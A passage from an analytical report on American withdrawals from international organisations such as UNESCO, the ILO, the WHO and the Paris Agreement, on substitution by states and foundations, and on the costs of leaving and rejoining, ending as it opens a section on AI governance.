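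He also describes the paper as work in progress that has not dealt with selection, the possibility that the institutions the United States leaves differ from those it keeps. The 2025 article found that the United States withdrew its support from 24% of the organisations that decide by majority vote, but only 15% of those with weighted votes and 13% of those that require unanimity. It tends to leave organisations it cannot control, and some of these may never have depended on it much. The World Bank, where the United States has far more influence, might fare worse after an American exit than the average suggests.

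### When do organisations die?

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas use a larger sample to study a narrower question. They follow 532 formal organisations from 1909 to 2014 and look at withdrawals by any country. They count an organisation as dead when it has fewer than three members, goes ten years without a full meeting or closes its secretariat, but not when another body absorbs or replaces it. Of the 532, 136 died. Unlike ExitUS, the sample includes organisations that no country left, which allows a comparison with those that had withdrawals.

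The main model covers the 485 organisations with complete data. It estimates how much an organisation's risk of death changes in the year after a member announces that it will leave. The model gives this change as a hazard ratio, which is *e* raised to the power of the coefficient. A ratio of 1 means no change, and 2 means double the risk.

| Who announces a withdrawal | Coefficient | Hazard ratio | Statistically significant? |
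|---|---:|---:|---|
| Any member | 0.455 | 1.6 | No |
| A founding member | 1.664 | 5.3 | Yes |
| An economically powerful member | −36.989 | Almost 0 | Yes, but not a credible effect size |

The study finds no general effect of withdrawal, but the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% range runs from about 0.4 to 6, which does not rule out serious harm. The histories of the organisations that died are better evidence. Only 7% of them had lost a member through withdrawal beforehand, so most must have died for other reasons. The study also finds no significant effect when several members leave in the same year.

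An organisation's risk of death is about five times as high when a founder leaves. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that a departing founder takes away some of the organisation's legitimacy and original purpose. But founders may also leave because an organisation is already failing. The Common Afro-Malagasy Economic Organization, a group of former French colonies, lost four founders in 1965 and 1974 amid disputes about its aims and its relations with France. The same disputes seem to explain both the departures and the organisation's death in 1985.

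The evidence on founders is also thin. About 0.7% of organisations died in an average year. Even at five times that rate, the 74 founder withdrawals in the data would lead to only two or three deaths in the following year, so the uncertainty is wide, from about 1.4 to almost 20 times the normal risk.

The result for powerful states is harder to interpret. The coefficient of −37 probably reflects that no organisation in the sample died in the year after a powerful member announced its withdrawal. Taken literally, it would mean that the departure of a powerful member divides the risk of death by more than ten thousand trillion, but statistical software produces numbers like this when one group contains no deaths. The model fits better the closer the estimated risk gets to zero, so the coefficient keeps falling until the program stops.

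That would not be surprising, because the data contain 100 withdrawals by powerful states, and the normal death rate implies fewer than one death in the following year. Over a longer period, five of the 51 organisations that lost a powerful member died, compared with a quarter of all organisations. But powerful states may belong to organisations that are more likely to survive anyway.

Better evidence supports the more modest claim that losing a powerful member can push an organisation to reform. The United States left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 1996, which cost it a quarter of its budget. The organisation cut staff and restructured. Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland promised substantial extra money.

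An organisation is less likely to survive when the departing state controls what the organisation was created to manage. Australia produced about 30% of the world's bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, when it announced in 1991 that it would leave the International Bauxite Association. The association never recovered and no longer existed by 1997.

These results give no clear prediction for an American exit. The United States is often both a founder and a powerful state, and the study estimates those two effects in separate models, so they cannot simply be added together. The study reports that none of the 12 organisations the United States left between 1919 and 2011 died, but it also lists the International Tin Council among the deaths. The United States dropped out of the council in 1982 by not signing its renewed agreement, and the council collapsed after tin prices fell.

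The results for founders and powerful states are no longer significant when the count starts from the date a withdrawal takes effect. The researchers suggest that the other members may have adapted by then, which would make the notice period the most dangerous time for an organisation.

### What could the remaining members replace?

Five cases from Trump's first term show why the type of loss matters. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The United States left in 2018, but China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany stayed. The European Union, which coordinated the deal and had a good reputation in Tehran, at first persuaded Iran to keep to it.

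But Iran had joined largely for the economic benefits, which American sanctions could take away. Heinkelmann-Wild attributes the failure to American dominance of the world's financial networks, which the Europeans tried and failed to get around. Iran stopped complying. Powerful members wanted to save the deal, but they could not replace the benefits Iran had lost. League governments had faced a similar problem when they considered cutting off Italy's oil.

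The Treaty on Open Skies failed for a different reason. Its main purpose was to let Russia and the NATO countries watch one another from the air. After the United States left in 2020, Russia used the American exit to justify its own. The remaining countries could still fly over each other, but the treaty no longer served its main purpose.

The UN Population Fund (UNFPA) mainly lost money, which other governments could replace. Its staff defended it against the Trump administration's accusations, with help from campaign groups, and persuaded other members to pay more. The UN agency for Palestinian refugees (UNRWA) tried the same approach after losing its American funding, but failed. Its management had a poor reputation and its work was politically controversial, so other donors also cut their contributions, and it had to reduce its services. Both agencies lost American money under the same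 president, and the main difference was how willing other governments were to pay.

The United States stayed in the World Trade Organization (WTO) but blocked the appointment of appeal judges. *Donald Trump and the survival strategies of international organisations* (Dijkstra, von Allwörden and colleagues, 2024) finds that WTO officials lacked the leadership and structure to plan a response. The European Union instead organised a group of major trading powers that set up a substitute system for appeals. It works for disputes between governments that have joined it. The United States has not joined, so the system cannot issue a binding ruling against American tariffs, which the original court could do.

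### Will other governments step in again?

Heinkelmann-Wild's later book manuscript, based on the WTO, the Iran deal and the two UN agencies, puts more weight on the choices of alternative leaders, who must be willing as well as able to act. The 2021 model counts powerful members but does not measure whether they want to lead, so its prediction would be the same for an eager European Union as for a reluctant one.

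Evidence from Trump's first term may not apply to the exits since 2025. Heinkelmann-Wild (2025), in *(De-)Coding “America First”*, examines 41 challenges to 24 institutions during that term and finds the institutions largely resilient. But these challenges include public criticism and demands for reform, which are easier to survive than a withdrawal. European governments were also more willing to lead then. In an interview for LMU's *As US disengagement puts global institutions to the test, what’s sustaining them* (2025), Heinkelmann-Wild says these governments still praise international institutions but do less to support them.

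He gives several reasons. Right-wing populists have gained influence in Europe, and the pandemic weakened both its economies and public trust in international organisations. Russia's war against Ukraine has diverted money to defence and made European governments afraid to provoke the United States, which they rely on for protection. He argues that they could still afford to act, because international institutions cost little compared with defence. But if he is right about their reluctance, survival rates from earlier exits may overstate how many regimes will survive the current ones.

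Some organisations have made themselves less dependent on American money. The United States once supplied more than 20% of UNESCO's budget. After it rejoined under President Biden, its share was only about 8%, so the withdrawal now under way puts much less of UNESCO's budget at risk.

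## Can American states, cities, firms and foundations stand in for Washington?

After each of the main exits, Americans outside the federal government stepped in, as did other governments. Foundations paid for the League's health work and for part of the climate secretariat's work. States built carbon markets after Bush rejected Kyoto, and several states have joined a WHO network since January 2026. They have replaced expertise and small sums of money fairly well, but only part of the missing emission cuts and none of Washington's votes or treaty obligations.

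### Money

The Rockefeller Foundation probably came closest to standing in for an absent government. *American membership of the League of Nations* (Tournès, 2017) estimates that private American organisations gave the League between $5.6 million and $6.6 million from 1922 to 1945. About $3.9 million went to the technical sections, covering 15% of their budget excluding salaries, buildings and pensions. Britain, the largest contributor among the members, paid 9.4% of the League's total spending in 1925. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, but Americans may well have been the largest single source of money for the technical work.

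The grants mattered most where League members had provided almost nothing. In 1921 the League's health committee set up a service to collect reports of epidemics in Eastern Europe and send them to national health authorities. By 1924 the foundation was paying 92% of the service's budget. It also recommended Edgar Sydenstricker, the American statistician who ran the service in 1923 and early 1924 and extended its reports to much of the world. The number of health administrations sending in statistics rose from 62 in 1924 to 116 in 1926. Governments set their contributions annually, but foundation grants usually lasted three to five years, so the staff could plan further ahead. In 1927 John D. Rockefeller Jr. also gave $2 million of his own money for a library.

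The American government belonged to an older health office in Paris and lobbied for that office, rather than the League of Nations, to collect the world's data on epidemics. Rockefeller Foundation money helped the League open a bureau in Singapore that sent reports from Asia to Geneva by radio, and governments gradually began sending their data to the League. By the end of the 1920s, Washington had stopped backing the Paris office.

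Michael Bloomberg's foundation has played a similar role at the UN climate secretariat, where American dues for 2026 were only €8.5 million. The WHO's losses are far too large for a foundation to cover. The Gates Foundation gave it about $830 million in 2022–23, roughly a tenth of its revenue, compared with 15.6% from the American government. But the foundation was already giving that much before the United States left, so its grants do not replace the lost American money. Most of its grants are also for particular diseases, above all polio.

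Private donors can also take control of what they pay for. The Rockefeller Foundation supplied over half the funding of the International Studies Conference, a League network of scholars, by 1935 and nearly all of it by 1939. In 1937 it imposed its choice of director, against the advice of the head of the institute that had created the network. The conference then switched from studying collective security to trade. Tournès argues that such grants made the technical bodies more independent of the League's central administration and helped the League to break up. That is plausible for the scholars' network, but failures over Manchuria and Ethiopia surely did more to discredit the League.

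### Expertise

When Germany overran France in 1940, the League of Nations' economists needed somewhere safe to work. The League was unlikely to ask a non-member for refuge, and the American government was unlikely to offer it in an election year. Frank Aydelotte, the director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, avoided this problem by arranging a private invitation with Princeton University and the Rockefeller Foundation. He also obtained the private support of the State Department and the White House, according to the Institute's *The League of Nations at IAS*.

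The Princeton group grew from 11 officials to 35. Its members helped set up the UN's relief agency in 1943 and drafted plans for the 1944 Bretton Woods conference, which created the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. But their independence suffered, and *Exile Economics* (Ekbladh 2010) concludes that their wartime work mostly served American plans for the post-war order. It also describes how wartime censorship kept reliable economic data from them, including American data, and how governments and new UN agencies gradually hired away the staff. The private hosts who had rescued the economists from Europe could not give them access to information that governments controlled.

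American states have tried to keep up a similar exchange of information with the WHO. In January 2026 California became the first to join the WHO's Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, which links health agencies, laboratories, universities and aid groups. Illinois, New York State and New York City had followed by 12 February (Cullinan 2026, *WHO Welcomes US States to its Global Disease Outbreaks Network*). Colorado joined in March, and Washington State announced on 1 April that it had joined.

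Federal officials used to join the WHO's weekly calls about health emergencies, and Michigan Public (2026) reported that a California official now joins them. *Washington joins the World Health Organization's Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network*, from the Washington State Governor's Office, lists early warnings, technical help, training and support during outbreaks as benefits of membership.

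Global health experts mostly see the decision to join as a symbolic protest against the federal withdrawal, though it helps both sides, according to Devex's *What's behind US states joining WHO's outbreak response system*. The early warnings are useful, but they reach only the places that have joined. No state can replace the staff and laboratories of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or pay the dues Washington owes.

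Researchers have been more successful at replacing data on American emissions. By 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency had failed to publish its greenhouse gas inventory for two years in a row. The University of Maryland built a substitute that follows the agency's earlier method and covers 2005 to 2024, according to Rhodium Group's *Taking Stock 2026 Technical Appendix* (2026). States are also expanding their own reporting rules, but these leave gaps. A state generally cannot demand reports from a company with too little connection to it, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*.

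### Local versions of Kyoto

In 2005, 141 American mayors promised to cut their cities' emissions to 7% below the 1990 level, the target the United States had negotiated at Kyoto. Hundreds more mayors signed later. The Federation of American Scientists' *Four Innovations Driving Climate Progress in State Government* cites the promise as evidence that cities took the lead. But a city controls only some of its emissions, mainly through buildings, land use and transport, and the mayors faced no penalty for failing. There seems to be no reliable total of the cuts they achieved.

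The north-eastern states had more power over emissions because they regulate electricity companies. Seven governors agreed in 2005 to create the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, which began in 2009 with ten states. It limits carbon dioxide from power stations, which must buy a permit for each ton they emit. The states spend much of the permit money on saving energy.

Emissions fell quickly, partly because of cheap natural gas and the recession. The economists Brian Murray and Peter Maniloff estimated in 2015 that the region's power stations would have emitted 24% more without the programme, which accounted for about half of the drop. Later work by Maniloff and Harrison Fell found that some electricity generation had moved to gas plants in neighbouring states, so the programme reduced total emissions by less than it reduced the region's.

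California's 2006 climate law covered the whole economy and required the state to return to its 1990 emissions by 2020. California met that target in 2016, but as with the north-eastern market, the law was only part of the reason. The recession had also lowered emissions, and solar power had become much cheaper. Although California is known for its climate policy, its target was weaker and later than the 7% cut agreed at Kyoto, which Washington turned down.

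These programmes survived several changes of president. Craig Holt Segall, writing in *Ecology Law Quarterly*, argues that varied local programmes are harder to undo than a single national one, which a court or a new administration can quickly reverse. The north-eastern market's record supports this, although its members can leave. New Jersey left at the end of 2011 under a Republican governor and returned in 2020 under a Democrat. Virginia joined in 2021 and left three years later. The market kept operating both times, much as the Paris Agreement did after the first American exit.

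### Did the Paris pledges deliver?

After President Trump announced the first US exit from the Paris Agreement in 2017, nearly 4,000 states, cities, companies, universities and other groups joined "We Are Still In", a coalition that promised to keep working towards the agreement's goals. The governors of California, New York and Washington State founded the US Climate Alliance the same year. It now has 24 governors, whose states and territories have 55% of the country's people and produce about 40% of its emissions. A newer coalition, America Is All In, includes the Alliance as well as businesses, a network of 350 mayors and other groups.

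In 2020, America's Pledge, a research initiative supported by Bloomberg Philanthropies, tried to calculate the combined effect of all these promises. Its researchers surveyed the 50 states, the 285 largest cities and a set of companies. They removed overlaps, so a city's promise to buy solar power did not count twice if state law already required it. They put the results into a model of the national economy. For existing measures, they counted a promise to cut emissions only if something binding backed it.

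In a more ambitious scenario, leading states would expand policies like those of California and New York, a second group would move towards such policies more slowly, and the rest would change little.

The table compares these projections with the estimate for 2025 in *Preliminary US Greenhouse Gas Emissions Estimates for 2025* (Gaffney and King, 2026) and the latest forecast for 2030 in *Taking Stock 2026* (Rhodium Group, 2026). Rhodium Group, an independent research firm, published both reports.

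| National emissions compared with 2005 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---:|---:|
| President Obama's Paris target | 26–28% lower | None |
| America's Pledge: existing measures | 19% lower (range 17–21%) | 25% lower (range 21–29%) |
| America's Pledge: states, cities and firms do much more | Not estimated | Up to 37% lower |
| Result for 2025, latest forecast for 2030 | 18% lower | 26–29% lower |

The projection for existing measures was accurate, but this does not show that the local promises worked, because the projection also included federal policies and coal plant closures that owners had already planned. In May 2017, before most of the new promises, Rhodium Group had projected a cut of 15–18% by 2025 without fully counting state and city action. The actual cut of 18% fits both projections, so the promises could have added anywhere from nothing to a few percentage points.

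Comparing states gives a similar result. The U.S. Climate Alliance (2025) reports that its members' emissions fell by 24% between 2005 and 2023, compared with 16% in the other states. If its members had cut only 16%, the national reduction would have been about 16% instead of 19%, so a rough estimate is that the members' faster cuts contributed three percentage points.

Some of that difference would probably have existed without the Alliance, which began 12 years into the period. Its current members may also have started with different industries and power stations, or joined because they were already cutting emissions. Most of their emissions cuts came from cleaner electricity generation, where emissions fell by 45%.

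The Alliance had promised to cut emissions to at least 26% below the 2005 level by 2025, and in September 2025 it said it was within the margin of error of that target. But national emissions rose by about 2% between 2023 and 2025. If the members' emissions rose at the same rate, they ended 2025 about 23% below the 2005 level and missed the target. Colorado expected to miss its own target, a 26% cut that its legislature had written into law in 2019. The state had fallen at least a year behind schedule, largely because of vehicle emissions, according to the Denver newspaper Westword. Federal cuts to clean energy incentives then set it back further.

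The governors have next promised a 50–52% cut by 2030, according to the U.S. Climate Alliance's *Alliance Governors Spotlight Clean Energy Affordability Solutions* (2026), which would require them to cut emissions several times as fast as they have since 2005. The Environmental Defense Fund's *U.S. States Can Make Significant Impact on U.S. Emissions Despite Federal Headwinds* calculates that states with climate commitments could close only a third of the gap to the American Paris target even if they met all their goals. Researchers at the University of Maryland estimate that national emissions could still fall by up to 56% by 2035, but only if the federal government rejoins the effort after 2028.

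### Firms on both sides

Companies have worked against international regimes as well as for them. American oil exporters increased their sales to Italy in 1935 while League members were considering an embargo. In the 1990s the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group of oil, coal, car and manufacturing interests, campaigned against the Kyoto Protocol. In notes for a 2001 meeting with the group, the State Department wrote that President Bush had rejected the treaty partly because of the group's input. Several large members, including BP, Shell and Ford, had left by then.

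Business support for the Paris Agreement was broader, but it has weakened where keeping a promise began to hurt companies politically or commercially. Between December 2024 and January 2025, the six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a UN-backed group whose members promised to bring the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050. The group closed in October 2025. Esty and Miskho describe other companies softening their targets or slowing their climate investments, though many have kept their plans.

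In 2025, 84% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 still reported a climate target, according to a survey of company disclosures in *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026). The paper also warns that many of these targets are at risk, so the number of companies with targets is a poor guide to how much they will cut emissions.

Contracts have lasted longer than announcements. During Trump's first term, several carmakers signed agreements with California to keep reducing vehicle emissions after the federal government relaxed its rules. Segall cites these agreements as an example of how local action can continue after a federal reversal. They worked because California is a huge car market with its own regulator, an advantage few states have.

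### What states may not do

States and cities cannot take the American seat in an international organisation. The WHO's full members are countries, and the parties to the climate convention are countries and the European Union. The Colorado General Assembly's *State Involvement in National and Global Public Health Networks* makes clear that joining the outbreak network did not make Colorado a member of the WHO.

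American governors, lawmakers and former officials filled venues at the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya and promised that the country would one day return to the Paris Agreement, according to *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026). But they attended as observers and had no place in the negotiations, according to *Democrats attend UN climate talks* (Naharnet, 2026).

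The Constitution also forbids states to make treaties and requires them to get the consent of Congress for any "Agreement or Compact" with a foreign power. Since 1893 the Supreme Court has read the consent requirement narrowly, applying it mainly to agreements that give states more power at the federal government's expense. States can therefore make many informal arrangements with other countries.

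California tested how far a state can stand in for Washington by linking its carbon market with Quebec's in 2014, letting companies in either place use permits from the other. The Trump administration sued in 2019, arguing that the link was an unconstitutional treaty or compact. A federal judge in Sacramento rejected those arguments in 2020, partly because California and Quebec had created no joint authority and each remained free to change its own rules. The judge also rejected a claim that the link interfered with American foreign policy. The Biden administration dropped the appeal, so no higher court has ruled on the question.

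The agreement survived partly because it bound California loosely. A state promise as firm as a treaty commitment would be more useful to other countries, but it would also be more likely to need the approval of Congress. States that oppose a president's foreign policy can expect that approval only if Congress also opposes the policy.

Federal law can also override what a state does inside its own borders. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies for doing business with Burma, because it conflicted with federal sanctions. State AI laws that conflict with federal law could face similar challenges.

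The second Trump administration has used this power more aggressively in climate policy. In 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to challenge state and local measures that obstruct his energy policy. The government has since sued Hawaii and Michigan to stop them from suing oil companies, and challenged state laws that would charge fossil fuel producers for climate damage. In June 2025 Trump signed resolutions cancelling the federal permission California needs to set vehicle standards stricter than the federal ones. This also affected the many other states that had adopted California's standards.

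States and private groups can challenge federal policy in court. Esty and Miskho report that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the first Trump administration 163 times and won nearly 90% of the cases. They are less sure that lawsuits will succeed in the second term, because the Supreme Court has become more sympathetic to presidential power. California has kept its carbon market despite legal threats and in September 2025 extended it to 2045. But even a state that wins in court spends years defending its existing policies instead of adding new ones.

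### Which functions did they replace?

The table sets out how much Americans outside the federal government have replaced in each regime, counting Kyoto and both Paris exits together.

| What Washington withheld | League | Climate | WHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Much of it, for technical work | Secretariat funding, but not aid to developing countries | Very little |
| Expertise and data | Most of it, in health and economics | Much of the science and emissions data | Outbreak information for some states |
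| Rules at home | None on trade with aggressors | Carbon markets and climate laws in some states | Few |
| Emission cuts | Not relevant | Part | Not relevant |
| Votes and treaty obligations | None | None | None |

Private donors did best when an organisation needed millions of dollars and cared more about getting the work done than about having the American government's backing. They have not replaced hundreds of millions a year. States did best where they already had legal authority, as they do over power stations. Only the federal government could restrict exports to Italy, so neither foundations nor states could do what the League's oil embargo required.

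## What happens when the United States comes back?

Only the federal government can restore the votes and treaty obligations that American states and foundations could not replace. The United States withdrew from 12 formal international organisations between 1919 and 2011 and later rejoined six of them. In recent years it has rejoined both the Paris Agreement and UNESCO, but it has either left each again or is about to.

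### How often do leavers return?

In their 2024 study of how organisations die, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that states rejoined after 40% of withdrawals, and that economically powerful states rejoined after 49% (53 of 108). But in their 2026 policy brief, they say that about half of all leavers return, and in one place over half.

They do not explain the difference between 40% and half. New returns can hardly account for it, because that would take almost 40 more returns in a few years among the 387 withdrawals in their later dataset. They may have counted different sets of withdrawals. The "over half" figure probably combines withdrawals and suspensions. In Good Authority's *Good to know exiting an international organization*, the same scholars put the return rate at half for states that withdrew and almost 80% for the 101 cases in which an organisation suspended a member, which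 together give about 56% of all exits.

The six American returns in the 2024 study were mostly slow.

| Organisation | Notice of exit | Return | Years between |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| International Council for the Exploration of the Sea | 1919 | 1971 | 52 |
| Interpol | 1950 | 1958 | 8 |
| International Labour Organization | 1975 | 1980 | 5 |
| UNESCO | 1983 | 2003 | 20 |
| International Coffee Organization | 1993 | 2005 | 12 |
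| International Exhibitions Bureau | 2001 | 2017 | 16 |

Four of the six returns took more than a decade, longer than any modern presidency. The United States rejoined the Paris Agreement in 2021 and UNESCO in 2023 much faster, each time after a Democratic president reversed a Republican president's decision. Faster returns have also been less durable.

A country may rejoin an organisation that has not reformed. South Africa left the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization in the 1960s, when other African members were trying to take away its vote over apartheid. It rejoined in 1993, as apartheid was ending, and the organisation did not have to change. Reform may also fail to bring a country back. The United States left the UN's industrial development agency in 1996 and did not return after the agency reformed.

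Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that organisations are more likely to survive when the departing state returns. Some of that correlation is automatic, because a state cannot rejoin an organisation that no longer exists.

### UNESCO, 1984 to 2003

The United States told UNESCO in December 1983 that it would leave, and did so a year later. President Ronald Reagan's administration complained of an uncontrolled budget and poor management. It also accused UNESCO of hostility to a free press, because many members wanted a "new world information order" that would give governments more influence over the news. Britain left at the end of 1985. The two countries had paid about 30% of the budget, so UNESCO had to cut programmes and staff.

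UNESCO did reform after the United States left. A new director-general, who took over in 1987, dropped the most contested plans for the news media, and Britain returned in 1997. President Bill Clinton's administration accepted that UNESCO had improved but said the United States could not afford the dues.

President George W. Bush announced the American return to UNESCO in September 2002, in the UN speech where he made his case against Iraq, and said that the organization had been reformed. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas agree that budget cuts and new hiring policies mattered, but they also point to his search for international support for the Iraq war and the "war on terror". Reform made the return possible, but most of the reforms were already several years old, so American politics seems to have determined the timing.

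### The funding cut of 2011 and the second exit

The next break began in October 2011, when UNESCO admitted Palestine as a full member. American laws from 1990 and 1994 bar funding for any UN agency that does this, so the United States immediately stopped paying its dues, which were 22% of the total. President Barack Obama wanted to keep paying, but Congress would not change the law.

UNESCO froze hiring and cut back its programmes. For 2014 and 2015 its members approved a budget of $653 million but planned to spend only $507 million, 22% less. The United States remained a member, but in 2013 it lost its vote in the General Conference, where all members meet, because it had not paid for two years.

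The first Trump administration announced in October 2017 that the United States would leave UNESCO, citing the country's growing debt to the organization, the need for reform and anti-Israel bias. The exit took effect at the end of 2018. By then UNESCO had gone seven years without American dues, so the withdrawal cost it little extra money. The damage had come from the funding cut, which happened while the United States was still a member.

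UNESCO adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, while the United States was outside the organization. The text is not legally binding, but all 193 members at the time approved it, and the American government had no vote.

The Biden administration wanted a say in such standards and worried that China would shape them while the United States was absent. It also thought that UNESCO's management and finances had improved. Congress agreed in December 2022 to waive the funding ban, and the United States rejoined in July 2023, promising to pay $619 million in arrears over several years.

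UNESCO had conceded nothing on the issue that started the dispute. Palestine was still a member, and Congress had made an exception to its own rule. If the funding cut and the exit were meant to reverse Palestine's admission, they failed.

### The third exit

Two years after the United States returned to UNESCO for the second time, Trump again gave notice of withdrawal. UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025) reported the announcement in July 2025, and the exit is due to take effect on 31 December 2026. Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025) reported that Audrey Azoulay, then the director-general, said the administration had given the same reasons as seven years earlier, even though political tensions inside UNESCO had receded.

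UNESCO was better prepared this time. Azoulay said that voluntary contributions from governments and private donors had doubled since 2018 and that no layoffs were planned, according to Finestre sull'Arte's *Washington announces withdrawal from UNESCO*. The American share of UNESCO's budget fell from more than 20% to about 8%, but this probably overstates the drop in its dependence on American money, because the older figure was a share of dues and the newer one is a share of a total that includes voluntary contributions.

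Even 8% is enough to hurt particular programmes. The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, the part of UNESCO that coordinates ocean research and tsunami warnings, had a regular budget of $18.4 million for 2026 and 2027. Its planning slides show it preparing to spend only $16.3 million. Staff costs stay the same, so the money for everything else falls by 36%. The timing suggests that lost American dues are at least part of the reason.

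UNESCO has made comprehensive changes since 2017, but the UN Joint Inspection Unit's *Review of management and administration* (2026) still found significant problems. UNESCO has no central system for tracking its decisions, its governing bodies have overlapping duties, and its Executive Board uses outdated working methods. The board adopted a decision in response to the findings. The inspectors' complaints about management are reasonable, but Washington gave other reasons for leaving.

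*Here we go again*, a commentary from IGCC, a University of California research institute, argues that American threats to leave will not win reform without sustained diplomacy. UNESCO's history mostly supports this. The clearest reforms followed the longest American exit, when UNESCO had years to make them.

### Did leaving the labour organisation work?

The American exit from the International Labour Organization (ILO) is the best evidence that leaving can win concessions. Governments, employers and unions each have their own delegates at the ILO. When the United States gave the required two years' notice in November 1975, it objected that communist governments controlled their supposedly independent worker and employer delegates. It also objected that the ILO criticised labour abuses in some countries but ignored them in others, condemned governments without a proper investigation, and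 spent too much time on political disputes unrelated to labour. The last complaint was largely about Israel.

When the United States left the International Labour Organization (ILO) in November 1977, the ILO lost a quarter of its budget and cut spending and staff. Over the next two years, its members also moved towards the American position. They strengthened the independence of worker and employer delegates and examined complaints about labour rights in the Soviet bloc. President Jimmy Carter cited these changes when the United States rejoined in February 1980.

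Several things made the exit from the ILO more effective than the later ones from UNESCO. Washington had stated its demands two years before leaving, and most of them concerned procedures that members could change. Western governments and unions inside the ILO wanted many of the same changes. The American unions that had pushed for the exit were also willing to go back once they saw progress.

It is hard to know how much the exit achieved. Other members might have resisted Soviet influence anyway as relations between the superpowers worsened in the late 1970s. Carter also had an incentive to describe modest changes as a success, because his administration had carried out the withdrawal. But the changes matched the American complaints and came soon after the United States stopped paying, so the exit probably helped.

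### The return to Paris in 2021

Rejoining the Paris Agreement took the United States 30 days, and the country could evidently still bring governments together. In April 2021 Biden held a climate summit and promised to cut American emissions to 50–52% below their 2005 level by 2030, roughly twice Obama's target for 2025. That November the United States and the European Union launched a pledge to reduce methane emissions, and more than 100 countries joined.

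Money came back more slowly. Biden promised to raise American climate finance for developing countries to $11.4 billion a year by 2024, but Congress approved only about $1 billion for 2022. By the administration's count, climate finance reached about $11 billion in 2024, partly through development agencies' loans and investments, which needed less new money from Congress. The Green Climate Fund did not receive its first payment under Biden, $1 billion, until 2023. When Trump returned to office, the United States still had not paid the fund $1 billion of Obama's pledge or the additional $3 billion that Biden had pledged.

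Trust is harder to measure, but other governments had not forgotten the exit. In 2017 the chair of the group of least developed countries called it a betrayal. When the United States came back, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman compared its return to a truant student going back to class. American negotiators were asking other countries for promises up to 2030 but could not guarantee their own country's policy after January 2025. Trump then withdrew the United States a second time, which justified other governments' doubts about its commitments.

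### Does leaving damage a country's reputation?

*Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) measures whether other countries become less willing to join treaties with a state that has left one. It uses the UN's treaty register from 1945 to 2010 to examine 222 cases in which a country was the first to leave a treaty while others stayed. It compares the remaining members with similar countries that had never belonged to that treaty.

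In a simplified example of the comparison, before an exit each remaining member joins an average of 1.5 other treaties that the departing state already belongs to. After the exit, that average falls to 0.5. For countries outside the treaty, it falls from 1 to 0.5. Something other than the exit must explain the outsiders' drop of 0.5, so the study subtracts that amount from the members' drop of 1. The remaining drop of 0.5 is the estimated effect of the exit.

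Schmidt finds that after a state leaves a treaty, the remaining members join 7.9% fewer treaties with it over seven years. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that is 29 fewer ratifications out of an expected 368. The reduction was 5.3% after one year and peaked at 9.8% after four. After ten years, the members were still joining at a lower rate than before. Countries outside the treaty did not change their behaviour.

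Schmidt concludes that governments respond mainly to broken promises they have experienced themselves. Withdrawals are public, so if leaving simply gave a country a reputation for unreliability, outsiders should have reacted too. The effect is larger when an exit attracts more attention. It also spreads to other subjects after exits from economic and security treaties, but not after exits from environmental and human rights treaties.

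Almost every country belongs to the Paris Agreement and UNESCO, so on this theory an American exit offends nearly everyone. The damage from leaving Paris should stay mostly within environmental cooperation. But the 7.9% is an average across many countries and treaties, some of them minor, and the study does not test whether rejoining repairs the damage.

Trade cooperation may recover sooner. *New Deals “The Second After Leaving?”* (Bakaki and Böhmelt, 2023) finds that leaving an economic organisation makes a country less likely to ratify a new bilateral trade agreement, but that the effect wears off after about a year. The two studies do not necessarily conflict. A trade agreement offers each side a direct gain, which may outweigh an old grievance, whereas a treaty with dozens of members depends more on general goodwill.

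*The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2025) also finds that analysts rate countries that leave international organisations as politically riskier, and that these countries are less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. Leaving economic organisations causes limited material losses on average. The United States can avoid some of these penalties because it has a permanent seat on the Council and investors have many other reasons to hold American assets.

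### Will the next return be harder?

Cottiero argues that a future administration will find it easier to rejoin organisations than to rebuild trust and influence. The government has lost expertise and relationships through cuts at the State Department. Meanwhile, China has placed more of its nationals in UN jobs and pushed harder in budget negotiations. An administration that rejoins in 2029 could regain the American seat but have fewer people who know how to use it.

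This argument is based on how diplomacy works and includes no figures on how long lost expertise takes to replace. The first Paris exit offers some evidence against it, because knowledge can survive for a while outside government. Biden rehired negotiators from the Obama years, including Sue Biniaz, and they were working with other governments within weeks.

But that absence was short, and many career diplomats had stayed in their jobs. The State Department dismissed more than 1,300 employees in July 2025 and closed the office that handled climate negotiations. By 2029, some of the people a new president would want to rehire will have retired or built other careers. Cottiero is therefore probably right about the first few years after a return, although a determined administration could train or recruit new staff more readily than it could restore a lost reputation.

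The legal obstacles are mostly smaller. According to the International Bar Association's *Trump administration withdraws from dozens of international organisations in unprecedented move*, scholars generally agree that a later president could rejoin most of the bodies Trump has left, with the climate convention as the main disputed case. The WHO's members still treat the United States as a member that owes money, so a president might only need to pay and start attending again.

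Foreign public opinion need not prevent a return either. Arias reports in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* that public support for international cooperation remains largely intact around the world after an American exit. Governments have more reason for caution than voters do, because they have seen the United States leave, rejoin and leave the Paris Agreement within six years. They may hesitate to give it concessions or senior posts that the next president could abandon.

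## What has the United States built, refused or left in AI governance?

The United States has had very little to leave in artificial intelligence (AI) governance. Governments have agreed on few binding rules, and most of the bodies they have created are forums with no power over their members. The planned exit from UNESCO comes closest to a withdrawal, but UNESCO's AI recommendation was never binding. American support or opposition therefore shows mainly in which texts the government signs and how it votes at the UN.

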